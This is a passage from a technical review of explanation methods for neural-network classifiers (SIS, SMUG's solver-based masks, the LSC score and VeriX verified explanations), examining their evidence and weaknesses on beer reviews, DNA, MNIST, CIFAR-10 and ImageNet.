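| Aroma | 3.9% (17.3%) | 5.1% (18.3%) | 7.2% (84.0%) | 7.7% (89.7%) |
| Appearance | 2.6% (10.6%) | 3.0% (14.9%) | 3.7% (98.2%) | 3.7% (89.3%) |
| Palate | 2.4% (13.7%) | 2.8% (11.8%) | 3.0% (57.0%) | 3.2% (56.1%) |

The medians are close for appearance and palate, and the large differences are in the worst cases. Removing one word at a time, which ignores combinations, closes half to two-thirds of the gap between IG and SIS. Much of SIS's advantage therefore seems to come from measuring the effect of the fill directly.

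The comparison favored SIS. It rewarded short selections that pass the threshold under a particular fill, and SIS searches for exactly those, using that fill. LIME deleted words to estimate their importance, but the test replaced them with averages. IG's baseline matched the fill, but Carter and colleagues scored each word by adding up the absolute values of the credits for the numbers in its embedding. A word that strongly lowered the aroma rating could therefore rank as high as one that raised it, and including it early would delay reaching the threshold. This may account for some of the very long IG selections.

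In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compare several methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and random search, which draws random sets of words and keeps the best one. They usually limited each method to 1,000 passes through the network, and they tested two versions of the network on each of five text datasets. When the score was how much confidence the network kept on the selected words alone, random search beat LIME in nine of the ten comparisons and integrated gradients in all ten.

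When the score was how much confidence the network lost without the selected words, LIME beat random search in seven of the ten, so its rankings do contain useful information. Almost any method that checks its candidates against the sufficiency score should do well on it. The beer-review result shows that SIS finds short sufficient sets, but not that it describes the network better than IG or LIME. The SMUG paper later compared its own mask method, which is built on a logical solver, with SIS on beer reviews too.

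### Human sentences and DNA motifs

Human annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect in 994 of the reviews. Carter and colleagues first tested whether these sentences alone preserved the network's prediction, rather than assuming they were the correct explanation. Often the sentences did not preserve it. In one review the prediction hardly moved from 0.900, but in another it fell by 0.304 from 0.928. Across the reviews with positive aroma predictions, the SIS words tended to lie more within the human sentences when those sentences preserved more of the prediction, with a correlation of 0.491.

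The correlation is reassuring because it shows that SIS is consistent with the network's response to longer passages, but some of it follows from the method. SIS words are sufficient by themselves, so sentences that contain them will usually keep the prediction high.

The DNA experiment compares the explanations with binding patterns known independently of the network. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA at places matching a short pattern, called a motif, and the JASPAR database lists many known motifs. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each of 422 datasets of 101-letter DNA sequences to predict whether a particular protein would bind. They explained the sequences with the top 10% of scores, using an equal mixture of the four DNA letters as the fill, then aligned each method's selected letters with the known motif and measured how far the two diverged.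 SIS selections were significantly closer to the motifs than those of every other method.

This is the strongest evidence for SIS in the study, because the motifs come from biology rather than from the network's response to masked inputs. It still depends on the networks having learned the motifs. Carter and colleagues argue that the networks must have, because they predict binding so accurately, but a network could also have used other patterns in the sequences, and a faithful explanation would then have scored worse. The measure also adds a fixed penalty for every selected letter outside the motif, which favours short selections over long ones, though not one selection over another of the same length.

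### Similar accuracy, different evidence

The third dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.7. The subsets helped explain mistakes. The researchers altered an image of a 9 so that a convolutional network classified it as a 4 with high confidence. The change was hard to see in the image, but the sufficient subsets now contained strokes typical of a 4.

Carter and colleagues also compared this convolutional network (99.1% test accuracy), which combines information from neighbouring pixels, with a fully connected one (98.3%), which doesn't treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's subsets were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the fully connected network's pixels were spread across it. They conclude that the convolutional network would more easily mistake other symbols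 with similar strokes for a 4.

On beer reviews, they compared the recurrent network with a convolutional one that looks at three words at a time. The two predicted aroma about equally well, with correlations of 0.756 and 0.741 between predicted and true ratings. The convolutional network often needed only general praise. All 56 subsets consisting of "delicious" came from it, as did all 23 consisting of "very nice". The recurrent network supplied 70% of a group of subsets built around "complex aroma", which suggests it was better at separating praise for the smell from praise for the beer as a whole.

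In both tasks, subsets from one network usually failed to reach the threshold in the other. This is weak evidence that the two types differ, because a later study by the same group found that subsets can fail to transfer even between two networks of the same type. The contents of the subsets are better evidence, although the original study trained only one network of each type for these comparisons. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* found similar variety among 15 ImageNet classifiers, whose approximately minimal pixel sets covered between 5% and 25% of the image on average and overlapped little between different families of networks.

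### Overinterpretation

In the later study, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues define overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people. They ran SIS on three types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks stayed at least 99% confident on subsets averaging 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or about 25 of its 1,024 pixels.

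The researchers then reduced every test image to the last 5% of pixels to survive backward selection. The networks were almost as accurate on these fragments as on full images, and slightly more confident. ResNet18, for example, scored 94.8% on the fragments and 95.2% on full images. Four people who classified 100 of the fragments were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. People score about 94% on full images.

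Backward selection one pixel at a time was too slow on ImageNet photographs, so a faster version used gradients to choose 100 pixels to remove at each step. Inception v3 needed 9% of the image on average to stay at least 90% confident. The remaining pixels for "pizza" traced the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky.

#### Evidence for a real pattern in the data

One explanation is that the photographs contain real statistical patterns that people don't notice and networks learn to use. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the 5% fragments alone. These networks classified test fragments with 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy, close to that of networks trained and tested on full images. With 5% of pixels chosen at random, accuracy was only 50% to 54%.

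Poorly calibrated confidence did not explain the result either. After the researchers adjusted the two ResNets so that their confidence better matched their accuracy, the subsets grew only to 2.9% and 3.5% of the image.

The fragments also worked for new networks of a different type. Carter and colleagues took this as evidence that the patterns were not specific to the network that selected them. The table gives the new networks' accuracy, in per cent, for the pixels chosen by each network.

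| Pixels chosen by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |
| Nobody (full images) | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |

The results also cast doubt on this conclusion, because accuracy on fragments depends mainly on the network that selected the pixels and hardly at all on the one being trained. ResNet20 was more accurate on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected than on full images. This is probably because ResNet18 processed each whole image, including the test images, and kept the pixels that supported its own prediction. If so, the fragments would pass on ResNet18's predictions, including its mistakes.

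#### Evidence for an artefact of masked images

The positions of the pixels could even reveal the answer without their colours. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks that showed only which pixels an attribution method had ranked highest. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% on full images. The masks came from variants of IG and of another gradient method, not from SIS. Training a network on the SIS positions alone would show how much they reveal.

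Networks trained on full images classified each other's fragments poorly. A ResNet18 scored 94.8% on its own fragments, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, scored only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns are enough to classify these photographs and that each network learns its own. Another possible explanation is that backward selection finds pixels that one particular network happens to respond to when almost all the others are missing.

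On ImageNet, the original Inception v3 correctly classified only 0.75% of images that kept a random tenth of their pixels. A new copy trained on such images scored 64.5%, so much of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it in such unfamiliar inputs. A copy trained on the tenth chosen by backward selection scored 71.4%, only about seven points more than the copy trained on random pixels. The original scored 77.2% on full photographs.

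Another objection to retraining, raised in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), is that a retrained network is only a surrogate for the original. In the CIFAR-10 study, ResNet18 networks trained on fragments scored 20.9% on full images, so they had learned something quite different from the networks Carter and colleagues were explaining.

The positions of the selected pixels also depend partly on the search. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image, but moved toward the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version of the search found subsets concentrated at the edges, while the original version did not. Since only the gradient version was practical for ImageNet, the concentration of pixels along the borders of those photographs is weak evidence that Inception v3 relies on backgrounds. Carter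 and colleagues correctly reply that every subset is sufficient whichever search finds it. This shows that the networks give confident answers to images that people cannot recognise, but not that the same pixels decide the answer when the rest of the photograph is present.

Hase and colleagues argue that a network's answers to inputs unlike its training data depend partly on its random starting weights and its designers' choices, which an explanation is not supposed to describe. They therefore include masked texts in the training data. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the best sets from random search kept all of the ordinary network's confidence, but lost 15 percentage points of confidence with the retrained network. This suggests that some sets had been sufficient only because the ordinary network had not been trained on masked text. The changes on the other datasets were small.

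Carter and colleagues found something similar for images. When they removed a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing, the sufficient subsets grew larger, and accuracy on blurred, noisy and other corrupted images rose by five to six percentage points. They suggest that removing pixels disrupts the meaningless patterns. It also trains the network on images with missing pixels, so the result fits both explanations.

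It is also unclear whether small subsets indicate mistakes. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them, which would normally make the subsets larger. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* found the opposite on ImageNet, where the pixel sets of misclassified images were larger by 2.6 percentage points. That paper used a different search and required only that the top class stay the same, with no minimum confidence.

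## A logical solver's masks on ImageNet and beer reviews

The greedy search in SIS may miss the smallest sufficient subset because it considers removing only one feature at a time. An SMT solver can search more thoroughly. It is a program that determines whether any set of values satisfies a list of logical and arithmetic constraints. Some SMT solvers can also minimise a quantity and guarantee that no smaller value is possible.

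Google Research's *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (2021) introduced SMUG, which uses an SMT solver to find masks for image and text classifiers. Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues published the code as *smug saliency*, which runs on the Z3 solver. SMUG guarantees that a mask is minimal only under constraints on neurons in the network's first layer, not on the network's prediction.

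### Encoding a whole network

The most direct approach is to describe the entire classifier to the solver. Each feature i gets a variable Mi that must be 0 (remove) or 1 (keep), and its value xi becomes Mi × xi, so a removed feature has the value 0. Every later calculation in the network becomes a formula in these variables. A neuron adds its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. A ReLU neuron, the most common type, also replaces a negative result with zero, which the code by Google Research (2024) expresses as an if-then-else rule. The last constraints require the original class to score higher than every other class. The solver then looks for the solution with the smallest sum of the Mi.

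For the two-feature model min(1, x1 + x2) at the input (1, 1), the constraint for keeping the output at 1 is M1 + M2 ≥ 1. The solver first returns one of the two one-feature masks, depending on the details of its search. The code then adds a constraint that rules out that mask and runs the solver again. The second run would return the other single feature, and the third would return both. Unlike SIS, this procedure can list masks that overlap.

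Sahoo and colleagues tried the full encoding on a small MNIST network with 784 input pixels, one layer of 32 ReLU neurons and ten outputs. The solver often failed to finish. The paper's main text lists 41 of 100 images as solved, while the appendix lists 34 as solved within 60 minutes.

Even this network has about 10²³⁶ possible masks, and its 32 neurons can be on or off in about 4 billion combinations. A solver rules out most of these in large groups, but it has to rule out every smaller mask to guarantee that the one it found is the smallest. Google Research puts the usual limit for solver-based methods at about 5,000 neurons, and the first layer of Inception-v1, the ImageNet classifier in SMUG's main experiment, has about 800,000.

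Besides being slow, a solver that has to preserve only the final answer may use any pixels that produce it, including pixels that work only because the masked image is out of distribution. Carter and colleagues had the same problem with CIFAR-10 fragments that networks classified confidently but people could not recognise.

### The shortcut through the first layer

SMUG therefore describes only the first layer to the solver and uses IG to decide which of its neurons matter:

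1. **Ranking the neurons.** Let a be the list of first-layer activations, the neurons' outputs on the input. SMUG applies IG to these activations instead of the pixels, with a baseline of zero for every neuron. The credit of neuron j is aj × ∫₀¹ [∂F(αa) / ∂aj] dα.
2. **Writing the constraints.** For each of the k neurons with the most credit, SMUG requires the activation on the masked input to stay above a fraction γ of its original value.
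3. **Finding the mask.** The solver finds the smallest mask that satisfies all k constraints.
4. **Scoring the pixels.** Each pixel in the mask gets a score based on the IG credit of the selected neurons that read it. This turns the mask into a saliency map.

For a neuron with weights wji and bias bj, the constraint in the second step is:

Σi wji × Mi × xi + bj > γ × aj

Suppose a neuron compares two neighbouring pixels with weights of 1 and −1 and has no bias. If their brightnesses are 0.6 and 0.5, its activation is 0.1, and with γ = 0 the solver receives the constraint

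0.6 × M1 − 0.5 × M2 > 0.

The smallest solution keeps the first pixel and removes the second. A real constraint has the same form but more terms. Each first-layer neuron in Inception-v1 takes input from a 7 by 7 pixel square in three colour channels, so its constraint has 147 products.

Google Research's *image_saliency.ipynb* (2021), an example notebook for a slightly different version of Inception-v1, sets k to 3,000, less than 0.4% of the first-layer neurons, and γ to 0. It also uses one mask variable for each block of 4 by 4 pixels, which reduces the number of variables from 50,176 to 3,136. A square of 7 by 7 pixels touches at most nine blocks, so each constraint involves at most nine variables. The notebook allows the solver up to an hour.

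The code also includes a simple test of the solver step (Google Research, 2024). The test sets up four neurons, each equal to one mask variable and with an original activation of 1, and selects k of them at random. The solver should keep exactly k features, because dropping any of them would set a selected neuron to zero. This checks that the program solves the problem correctly, but not that the problem is the right one for explaining a prediction.

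### What the constraints guarantee

A SMUG mask keeps the selected first-layer neurons above their thresholds. The constraints do not cover the later layers, the other first-layer neurons or the predicted class.

As a result, SMUG's constraints can be too weak to preserve the network's prediction. Suppose one neuron supports "cat" with an activation of 0.9, another supports "dog" with 0.5, and the network chooses the class with the larger activation. If SMUG selects only the cat neuron and γ is 0, a mask that reduces that neuron's activation to 0.01 and leaves the dog neuron at 0.5 satisfies the constraint, even though the network would then predict "dog".

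They can also be too strict. Suppose the two-feature model has a single first-layer neuron that adds x1 and x2, and the next layer caps the sum at 1. At (1, 1) the neuron's activation is 2, so the constraint is M1 + M2 > 2γ. For γ < 1/2, one feature is enough. For 1/2 ≤ γ < 1, the mask has to keep both, although either one alone would leave the output at 1. The size of the mask therefore depends on γ as well as on the model.

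With γ = 0, a selected neuron only has to stay positive. A neuron with a positive bias stays positive even if the mask removes the entire input, so its constraint has no effect unless some of the kept pixels lower its sum.

A higher γ would not solve every problem, because each constraint sets a minimum activation but no maximum. In the example with two neighbouring pixels, removing the second raises the activation from 0.1 to 0.6, so the mask would pass even with γ = 1. The neuron now responds to the contrast between the first pixel and the zero beside it, which is much stronger than the slight contrast in the original photograph. First-layer neurons in image classifiers often detect edges and contrasts, so the solver may often be able to satisfy a constraint by creating an edge.

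Sahoo and colleagues argue that SMUG avoids the problem of out-of-distribution inputs because it applies the mask only to the linear sums of the first layer. The solver never uses the deeper layers' response to a masked image, so it cannot exploit their odd behaviour on such images. For the same reason, its solution does not show whether the network would still make the same prediction. SIS does check this, but it relies on the network's response to unfamiliar inputs.

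### Zero activations and zero pixels

SMUG has a baseline for its neurons and a fill for its pixels, and both are zero.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that zero activation is a natural baseline because a ReLU neuron outputs zero when it does not detect its pattern, and so passes nothing on to the next layer. A black pixel, by contrast, is still a colour and may carry information. They conclude that SMUG overcomes the difficulty of choosing a baseline for integrated gradients.

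Moving IG to the first layer helps with dark objects. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on a white background pixel and −1 on a black object pixel. With a black baseline, IG over the pixels gives the object pixel no credit, but IG over the neurons credits the neuron, and the scoring step can then pass this credit to both pixels.

However, the zero-activation baseline can be equivalent to a black image. If the first layer has no biases and black has the value 0, dimming a photograph to 30% of its brightness also reduces every first-layer activation to 30%. The path from zero activations to the actual ones is then the same as the path from the black image to the photograph. Both versions of IG divide up the same difference in the network's output, but one assigns it to pixels and the other to neurons. If the first layer has biases, the two paths differ.

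The masks again miss dark pixels. If a pixel's value is 0, Mi × xi is 0 whether Mi is 0 or 1. Keeping a block of such pixels makes the mask larger without changing any neuron, so the smallest mask never includes it. In the example with the white background and the black object, the solver drops the object pixel, even though the scoring step would have given it credit.

The shade that zero represents depends on how the program prepares the image. Google Research's code first stretches each photograph's values so that the lowest and highest match the ends of the network's input range. In the notebook, that range is 0 to 1 for Inception-v1, so zero is the darkest value in the photograph. For Inception-v3 it is −1 to 1, so zero is a mid-grey. The mask could therefore include a solid black area for Inception-v3 but not for Inception-v1, and the reverse is true of a solid mid-grey area.

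In MNIST, zero is the black background around the white digit. A minimal mask therefore always lies on the digit's strokes, which looks sensible but follows from the choice of fill. The gap at the top of an open 4 helps distinguish it from a 9, but no minimal mask can include the pixels in that gap.

### How the LSC score works

Sahoo and colleagues compared the saliency maps using the LSC score from Dabkowski and Gal (2017), *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. It measures whether a map identifies a small region from which the classifier can still recognise the object.

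Dabkowski and Gal crop the image instead of masking it because any fill can introduce new evidence, whereas every pixel in a crop comes from the photograph. A green fill, for example, may look like grass and make the network more likely to predict an animal often photographed on grass, such as a giraffe. An irregular mask can also act as an attack on the network. They show one that changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly but stopped the network from recognising the cat.

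The calculation starts by choosing a threshold and drawing the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel scored above it. The program enlarges the contents of this rectangle to the network's input size and records the network's confidence in the original class. If the rectangle covers a fraction A of the image and the confidence is p, the score is

log(max(0.05, A)) − log(p).

Lower scores are better. A rectangle that covers 0.2 of the image and gives a confidence of 0.7 scores −1.61 + 0.36, or about −1.25. The whole image with a confidence of 0.9 scores about 0.11. The limit of 0.05 prevents extreme scores for very small rectangles and makes −3.00 the best possible score.

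The choice of threshold favours maps that yield many different rectangles. Google Research's code tries about 100 thresholds for each map and keeps the best score, while a human annotator's box is scored only once. The network's outputs therefore help select the map's rectangle.

Cropping also changes the input in ways unrelated to the saliency map. It enlarges the object and, if the rectangle is not square, distorts its shape. Dabkowski and Gal accepted this distortion because it seemed to work well in practice. The SMUG code also stretches the contrast of each crop, so a detail from a dark part of the photograph may become brighter. Image classifiers often train on random crops, so enlarged crops may be closer to their training data than images with many blacked-out areas, but the score still measures the network's response to a new image.

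### ImageNet results

One of the comparison methods was Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Each channel in this layer is a small map, 7 by 7 in Inception-v1, of how strongly a learned pattern appears in different parts of the image. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's positions. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. It needs no baseline or fill, but its map is coarse and it does not check whether the highlighted area is sufficient for the prediction.

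Google Research reports scores for 3,304 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v1 classified correctly. The last column of the table gives the rectangle size that would produce each score if the network were fully confident.

| Map | LSC score (lower is better) | Equivalent rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| SMUG | −1.26 | 28% of the image |
| SMUG without minimisation | −1.23 | 29% |
| Grad-CAM | −1.10 | 33% |
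| Human box | −0.34 | 71% |
| IG | −0.29 | 75% |

The paper's text gives IG a score of −0.34, which is the human box's score in the table, so the two scores may have been mixed up. The difference hardly affects the comparison.

SMUG without minimisation skips the solver and assigns a value to every input pixel of the selected neurons. It scores 0.94 better than IG, and adding the solver improves the score by only another 0.03. Almost all of SMUG's advantage over IG therefore comes from applying IG to the first layer, keeping the top neurons and distributing their attribution over their input pixels.

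The solver mainly reduces mask size. SMUG keeps 17.7% of the image on average, compared with 43.3% without minimisation. Sahoo and colleagues explain that this barely affects the LSC score because the score depends on the size of the cropped rectangle, not on how many pixels inside it the map highlights. Cropping the image restores all the pixels that the solver removed, so the score can't show whether the solver removed the right ones.

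A simple comparison could have tested this. Keeping only the highest-scoring pixels can also give a mask size of 17.7% without the solver. Running the network on both masked inputs, with the same fill, would show whether the solver's mask preserves more of the prediction.

Grad-CAM scores nearly as well as SMUG. At the same confidence, its score corresponds to a rectangle about 17% larger than SMUG's. It needs only one forward pass and one partial backward pass through the network, with no solver. These results suggest that anyone who only wants a compact region the network recognises would gain little by using SMUG instead. SMUG's finer mask could still be useful for other purposes, but showing that would take different evidence.

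IG could score poorly even if it credits the right pixels, because its maps tend to be speckled and the rectangle has to contain every pixel above the threshold. Two bright specks in opposite corners make the rectangle cover the whole image, even if nearly all the credit is on the animal. A higher threshold may remove the specks, but also much of the animal. Grad-CAM's enlarged 7 by 7 map avoids this problem because it has no isolated pixels. SMUG also spreads credit over areas of at least 7 by 7 pixels before the solver removes some of them. Blurring the IG map before scoring it would show how much of the difference comes from smoothness alone.

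The human boxes also score worse than SMUG because an annotator's box encloses a whole object, whereas a network may need only part of it. In a picture of seals, the smallest sufficient region that Dabkowski and Gal show contains part of one animal's face, with the whiskers. Given only this region, the network was over 90% confident in "seal", although they thought even a person would struggle to recognise the animal. A box around all the seals would be more plausible but score worse.

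Google Research also reports that, for a photograph of a tabby cat on Inception-v3, IG assigned most of its attribution to the edge of the cat, while SMUG highlighted the face with and without minimisation. There is no independent evidence of which part the network used, so the example can't confirm that the face is the better explanation, although it looks like one. The notebook places the photograph in the corner of a larger white square, so 44% of the input is blank margin.

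### Boxes that beat every saliency map

Sahoo and colleagues showed how easily a method can exploit the LSC score. Their OptBox method divides the photograph into a 10 by 10 grid, tries rectangles made from the grid cells, and keeps the one with the best LSC score, all without calculating a saliency map.

In Google Research's code, each side of a rectangle has to span at least two cells, which leaves 2,025 rectangles to try. OptBox scores −2.27, much better than SMUG's −1.26 (lower is better). A fully confident prediction from about 10% of the image would get the same score as OptBox. Like the random search that Hase and colleagues tested, OptBox evaluates its candidates with the same measure that is later used to rank it.

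The researchers then tested OptBox on a picture containing a big cat and a small one, and OptBox chose the small cat. The network's confidence was 0.84 with both cats, 0.83 with the big cat alone and 0.15 with the small cat alone, so the big cat was both sufficient and necessary for a confident prediction.

This can happen because the crop is enlarged to fill the network's entire input. Suppose the small cat fits in 5% of the picture and the network is 80% confident when given the enlarged crop. The LSC score is then −2.77. If the big cat needs 40% of the picture and gives a confidence of 83%, its score is −0.73. The small cat's score is lower, and so better, because its crop covers less of the picture and the network classifies it at a larger size than it had there.

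OptBox shows that the network would recognise an enlarged photograph of the small cat, but this does not explain the network's prediction for the original picture. The same objection applies to the crops used to score SMUG, Grad-CAM and IG.

Sahoo and colleagues could reasonably defend using the score for a rough comparison, because these three methods do not search for good crops when they produce their maps and so have less opportunity to exploit it. But the score does not measure faithfulness, because a method can still benefit from producing compact maps, and the evaluation selects each map's best threshold. The lead of 0.16 over Grad-CAM is too small to outweigh these concerns.

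The two-cats test is more informative than the LSC score because it checks each cat at its original size. It shows that a good score can accompany a wrong explanation, but because it is a single constructed example, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary photographs.

### Beer reviews

SMUG's text experiment used the task of predicting a beer's aroma rating from its review, as Carter and colleagues had for SIS. The network was convolutional, so each first-layer neuron took a short run of neighbouring words as input.

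Each word has one mask variable, which multiplies every number in the word's embedding, so a removed word becomes a list of zeros. Real words are unlikely to have all-zero embeddings, so masking a word should change the input, whereas masking a black pixel does not. But a list of zeros may still affect the network in ways that an absent word would not. SIS replaces removed words with the average embedding instead, so differences between the words SMUG and SIS select may reflect the replacement values as well as the search methods.

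One example from Google Research is a review of a raspberry wheat beer, shown with the words that SIS, SMUG, SMUG without minimisation and IG select. Underlining marks the words that human annotators considered relevant. The reviewer praises the smell of "fresh bushels of raspberries" but complains that wheat and lemonade "fake-up" the aroma. Much of the rest criticises the taste as too sweet and syrupy. Near the end, the reviewer returns to the aroma and calls it good initially.

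A faithful selection doesn't have to match these annotations. For example, the network might use "syrupy" to predict a low aroma rating because reviewers who dislike a beer's taste often rate its smell low too.

The review, which ends with "too syrupy but not awful", also illustrates the weakness of keeping a neuron barely active. Suppose a selected neuron responds to "but not awful" as mild praise. With γ = 0, the solver may be able to keep this neuron positive with "not" alone. The mask would then satisfy the constraint but omit the words that make the phrase mild praise. SIS would keep "not" without "awful" only if its whole selection still produced the required rating.

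Sahoo and colleagues gave no LSC score for text. The score depends on cropping an image to a rectangle and enlarging it, and text has no equivalent operation. The shortest passage containing all the selected words could be almost the entire review, and deleting the words between them would create a different text.

Google Research's code includes a version for text, which replaces the area of the rectangle with the share of words kept. However, this version multiplies the mask by the saliency map instead of by the review. The network would therefore receive saliency scores instead of the numbers that identify words, so its confidence could not be used to judge the selected words.

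The beer-review comparison therefore relies on examples, although Google Research describes SMUG's results on images and text as quantitatively and qualitatively better than those of several other methods. Carter and colleagues tested SIS by replacing the words outside the mask and checking whether the predicted rating still passed the threshold. The same test would work here without any cropping, but SMUG's constraints do not require its masks to pass it.

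## Masks with a proof that the prediction holds

A verified explanation is a mask with a proof that the prediction holds for a whole range of fills. By contrast, SIS checks each subset with one fill, and SMUG's guarantee covers only the first layer of the network. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a system that finds verified explanations for image classifiers. Its successor, VeriX+, is faster and produces smaller masks (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*).

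A verified explanation is a set A of pixels that satisfies two conditions for a chosen limit ε:

- **The prediction holds.** If the pixels in A keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most ε, in any combination, the predicted class stays the same.
- **No pixel is spare.** For each pixel in A, some change of at most ε to that pixel and to the pixels outside A alters the predicted class.

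On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 lets a pixel with a value of 0.60 take any value from 0.55 to 0.65. Infinitely many images fit within such ranges, so testing examples can't establish the first condition. VeriX instead uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a statement about a network's output is true for every input in a region.

### Releasing pixels one at a time

VeriX starts with every pixel fixed and tries to release as many as it can:

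1. It puts the pixels in order.
2. It asks the verifier whether the class stays the same when the next pixel and all the pixels released so far vary by up to ε.
3. If the answer is yes, it releases the pixel for good. Otherwise it keeps the pixel in the explanation and records the verifier's counterexample, an altered image that the network classifies differently.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has dealt with every pixel.

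Wu and colleagues illustrate this with nine features. Going through them in order, the procedure releases 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 and keeps 4, 5 and 8, which form the explanation. Releasing more features can only add ways for the prediction to change, so the counterexample for feature 4 still works at the end and VeriX does not need to recheck that feature.

This resembles backward selection in SIS, but SIS tests every remaining feature before each removal, while VeriX fixes the order in advance and checks each feature once.

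### Sets that cannot shrink and the smallest set

The order can change the size of the result. For example, suppose a model has the score x1 + x2/2 + x3/2, where each feature lies between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 1 counts as positive. The input (1, 1, 1) has a score of 2. With ε = 1, a released feature can take any value from 0 to 1.

If the procedure starts with x1, it can release that feature, because the score falls to 1 at worst. It must then keep both x2 and x3, since releasing either could lower the score to 1/2. If it starts with x2 and x3, it can release both and keep only x1. Both {x2, x3} and {x1} are minimal, because no feature can be released from either set, but only {x1} is a minimum, the smallest such set. VeriX and VeriX+ guarantee a minimal set. Finding a minimum can require searching through exponentially many minimal sets.

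VeriX orders the pixels by setting each one to 0, or inverting its brightness, and measuring how much the network's confidence changes. VeriX+ varies each pixel by up to ε and calculates a lower limit on the predicted class's score. It tries to release the pixels with the highest limits first, since changing them lowers the score least.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban compared these orders on the same network, with the same search and verifier, in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026). On 100 images of traffic signs, the average explanation kept 852 of 1,024 pixels with the VeriX order and 290 with the VeriX+ order. Both explanations guarantee the prediction, so a reader who saw only the larger one could wrongly conclude that the network needs most of the picture.

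One partial remedy is to calculate a lower limit on the size of an explanation. If changing one pixel alone can change the class, every verified explanation must contain that pixel, so no verified explanation can have fewer pixels than the number of such pixels. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) derived provable limits on explanation size, which show how much larger a minimal set might be than the smallest one.

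The smallest explanation can be found exactly for additive models, whose score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. In the three-feature model, which is additive, releasing x1 lowers the score by at most 1, and releasing x2 or x3 lowers it by at most 1/2 each. The prediction holds as long as the total loss is at most 1. Releasing the features with the smallest losses first frees as many as possible, here x2 and x3, so {x1} is the smallest explanation. For a decision between two classes, this method requires a sort instead of a search through combinations of features.

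In a neural network, the loss from releasing one pixel depends on which others are free. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating a linear upper limit on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. Losses in this linear function add up, so FAME can release a batch of pixels together without choosing an order first. With more than two classes, each rival adds its own constraint on the total loss, which makes the exact optimum hard to compute. FAME's faster greedy choice came within about nine pixels of that optimum on average in a single round. The optimum is for the linear limit, and the network itself may allow more pixels to be released.

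### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The two-feature model f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) makes a positive decision when f is at least 0.75. At the input (1, 1), keeping either feature always gives an output of 1, so an explanation never needs to keep both. Whether it needs to keep one depends on the permitted fills.

| Fills for the removed features | Output with nothing kept | Smallest sufficient set |
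|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | one feature |
| 0.5 | 1 | empty |
| random values between 0 and 1, averaging the outputs | 0.83 | empty |
| every value within 0.5 of the original | at least 1 | empty |
| every value within 1 of the original | as low as 0 | one feature |

For SIS and for the causal pixel sets in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, the prediction must hold when **one fixed fill** replaces the rest of the input. Checking a set takes a single run of the network. The result doesn't carry over to other fills, and here changing the fill from 0 to 0.5 leaves the explanation empty.

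Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) borrow this approach from data compression in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. They keep a set of features, draw the others at random and measure the distortion, which is the squared difference between the new output and the original one, averaged over the draws. They look for the smallest set whose distortion stays below a chosen limit.

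If both features of the toy model are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared difference is 1/12 (about 0.083). A limit of 0.1 therefore gives an empty explanation, and a limit of 0.05 gives an explanation with one feature. The average can also hide failures. With nothing kept, the average output is 0.83, which is above 0.75, but 28% of the random fills produce a negative decision.

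The rate-distortion method averages the network's outputs for many inputs, whereas SIS with an average fill runs the network once on an average input. Macdonald and colleagues proved that even approximating the smallest set is computationally hard, so they replaced the keep-or-remove choice with continuous weights and estimated how randomness spreads through the network's layers. Their method is therefore not guaranteed to find the smallest set.

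In VeriX, the prediction must hold for **every fill in a range**. With ε = 0.5, both features stay at 0.5 or above, so their sum is at least 1, the output never falls and the explanation is empty. With ε = 1, both could drop to 0, so the procedure releases one and keeps the other. The explanation changes from empty to one feature at ε = 0.625, where the lowest possible sum, 2 − 2ε, equals 0.75.

A proof for the full range of pixel values would cover black, grey, noise and every other fill at once. It would also have to cover patterns that no photograph contains, including some that could change the network's prediction, so the mask might need to keep a very large set of pixels. VeriX+ avoids this by using a small ε, but its proof is then weaker evidence of how the network behaves when pixels are missing.

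### What a small ε leaves in the picture

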